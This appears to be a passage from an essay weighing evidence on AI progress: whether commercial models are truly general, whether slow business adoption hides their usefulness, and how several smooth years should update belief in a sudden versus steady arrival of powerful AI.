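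The record gives less evidence about whether capability is general. OpenAI sells the same model for spreadsheets, law and programming, which Hanson would not have expected in 2008. But it trained that model to follow the templates that professionals use for slides and documents, and a version set up for lawyers did better still on legal work. A product sold as general may therefore include a great deal of training for particular tasks.

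Slow adoption could make AI look less useful than it is. Perhaps today's models could already run much of the plumbing firm's office, and the firm hasn't adopted them yet. The Census figures fit this explanation, since nearly four-fifths of American firms still said they weren't using AI. But METR and Epoch AI know these models well and want them to work, and they still found that the models fell short on real tasks. If slow adoption were the main obstacle, AI should be much more useful at organisations like these. Another test would be to track sales of a model after its maker stops improving it. If buyers are merely slow, sales should keep rising for years.

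Several years of smooth progress haven't refuted Yudkowsky and Byrnes, because neither expected the jump to have happened by now. Suppose someone in 2023 thought sudden and steady arrival equally likely, and expected several smooth years with certainty under the steady view and with 80 per cent probability under the sudden view. Seeing those smooth years should lower their probability for the sudden view from 50 to 44 per cent.
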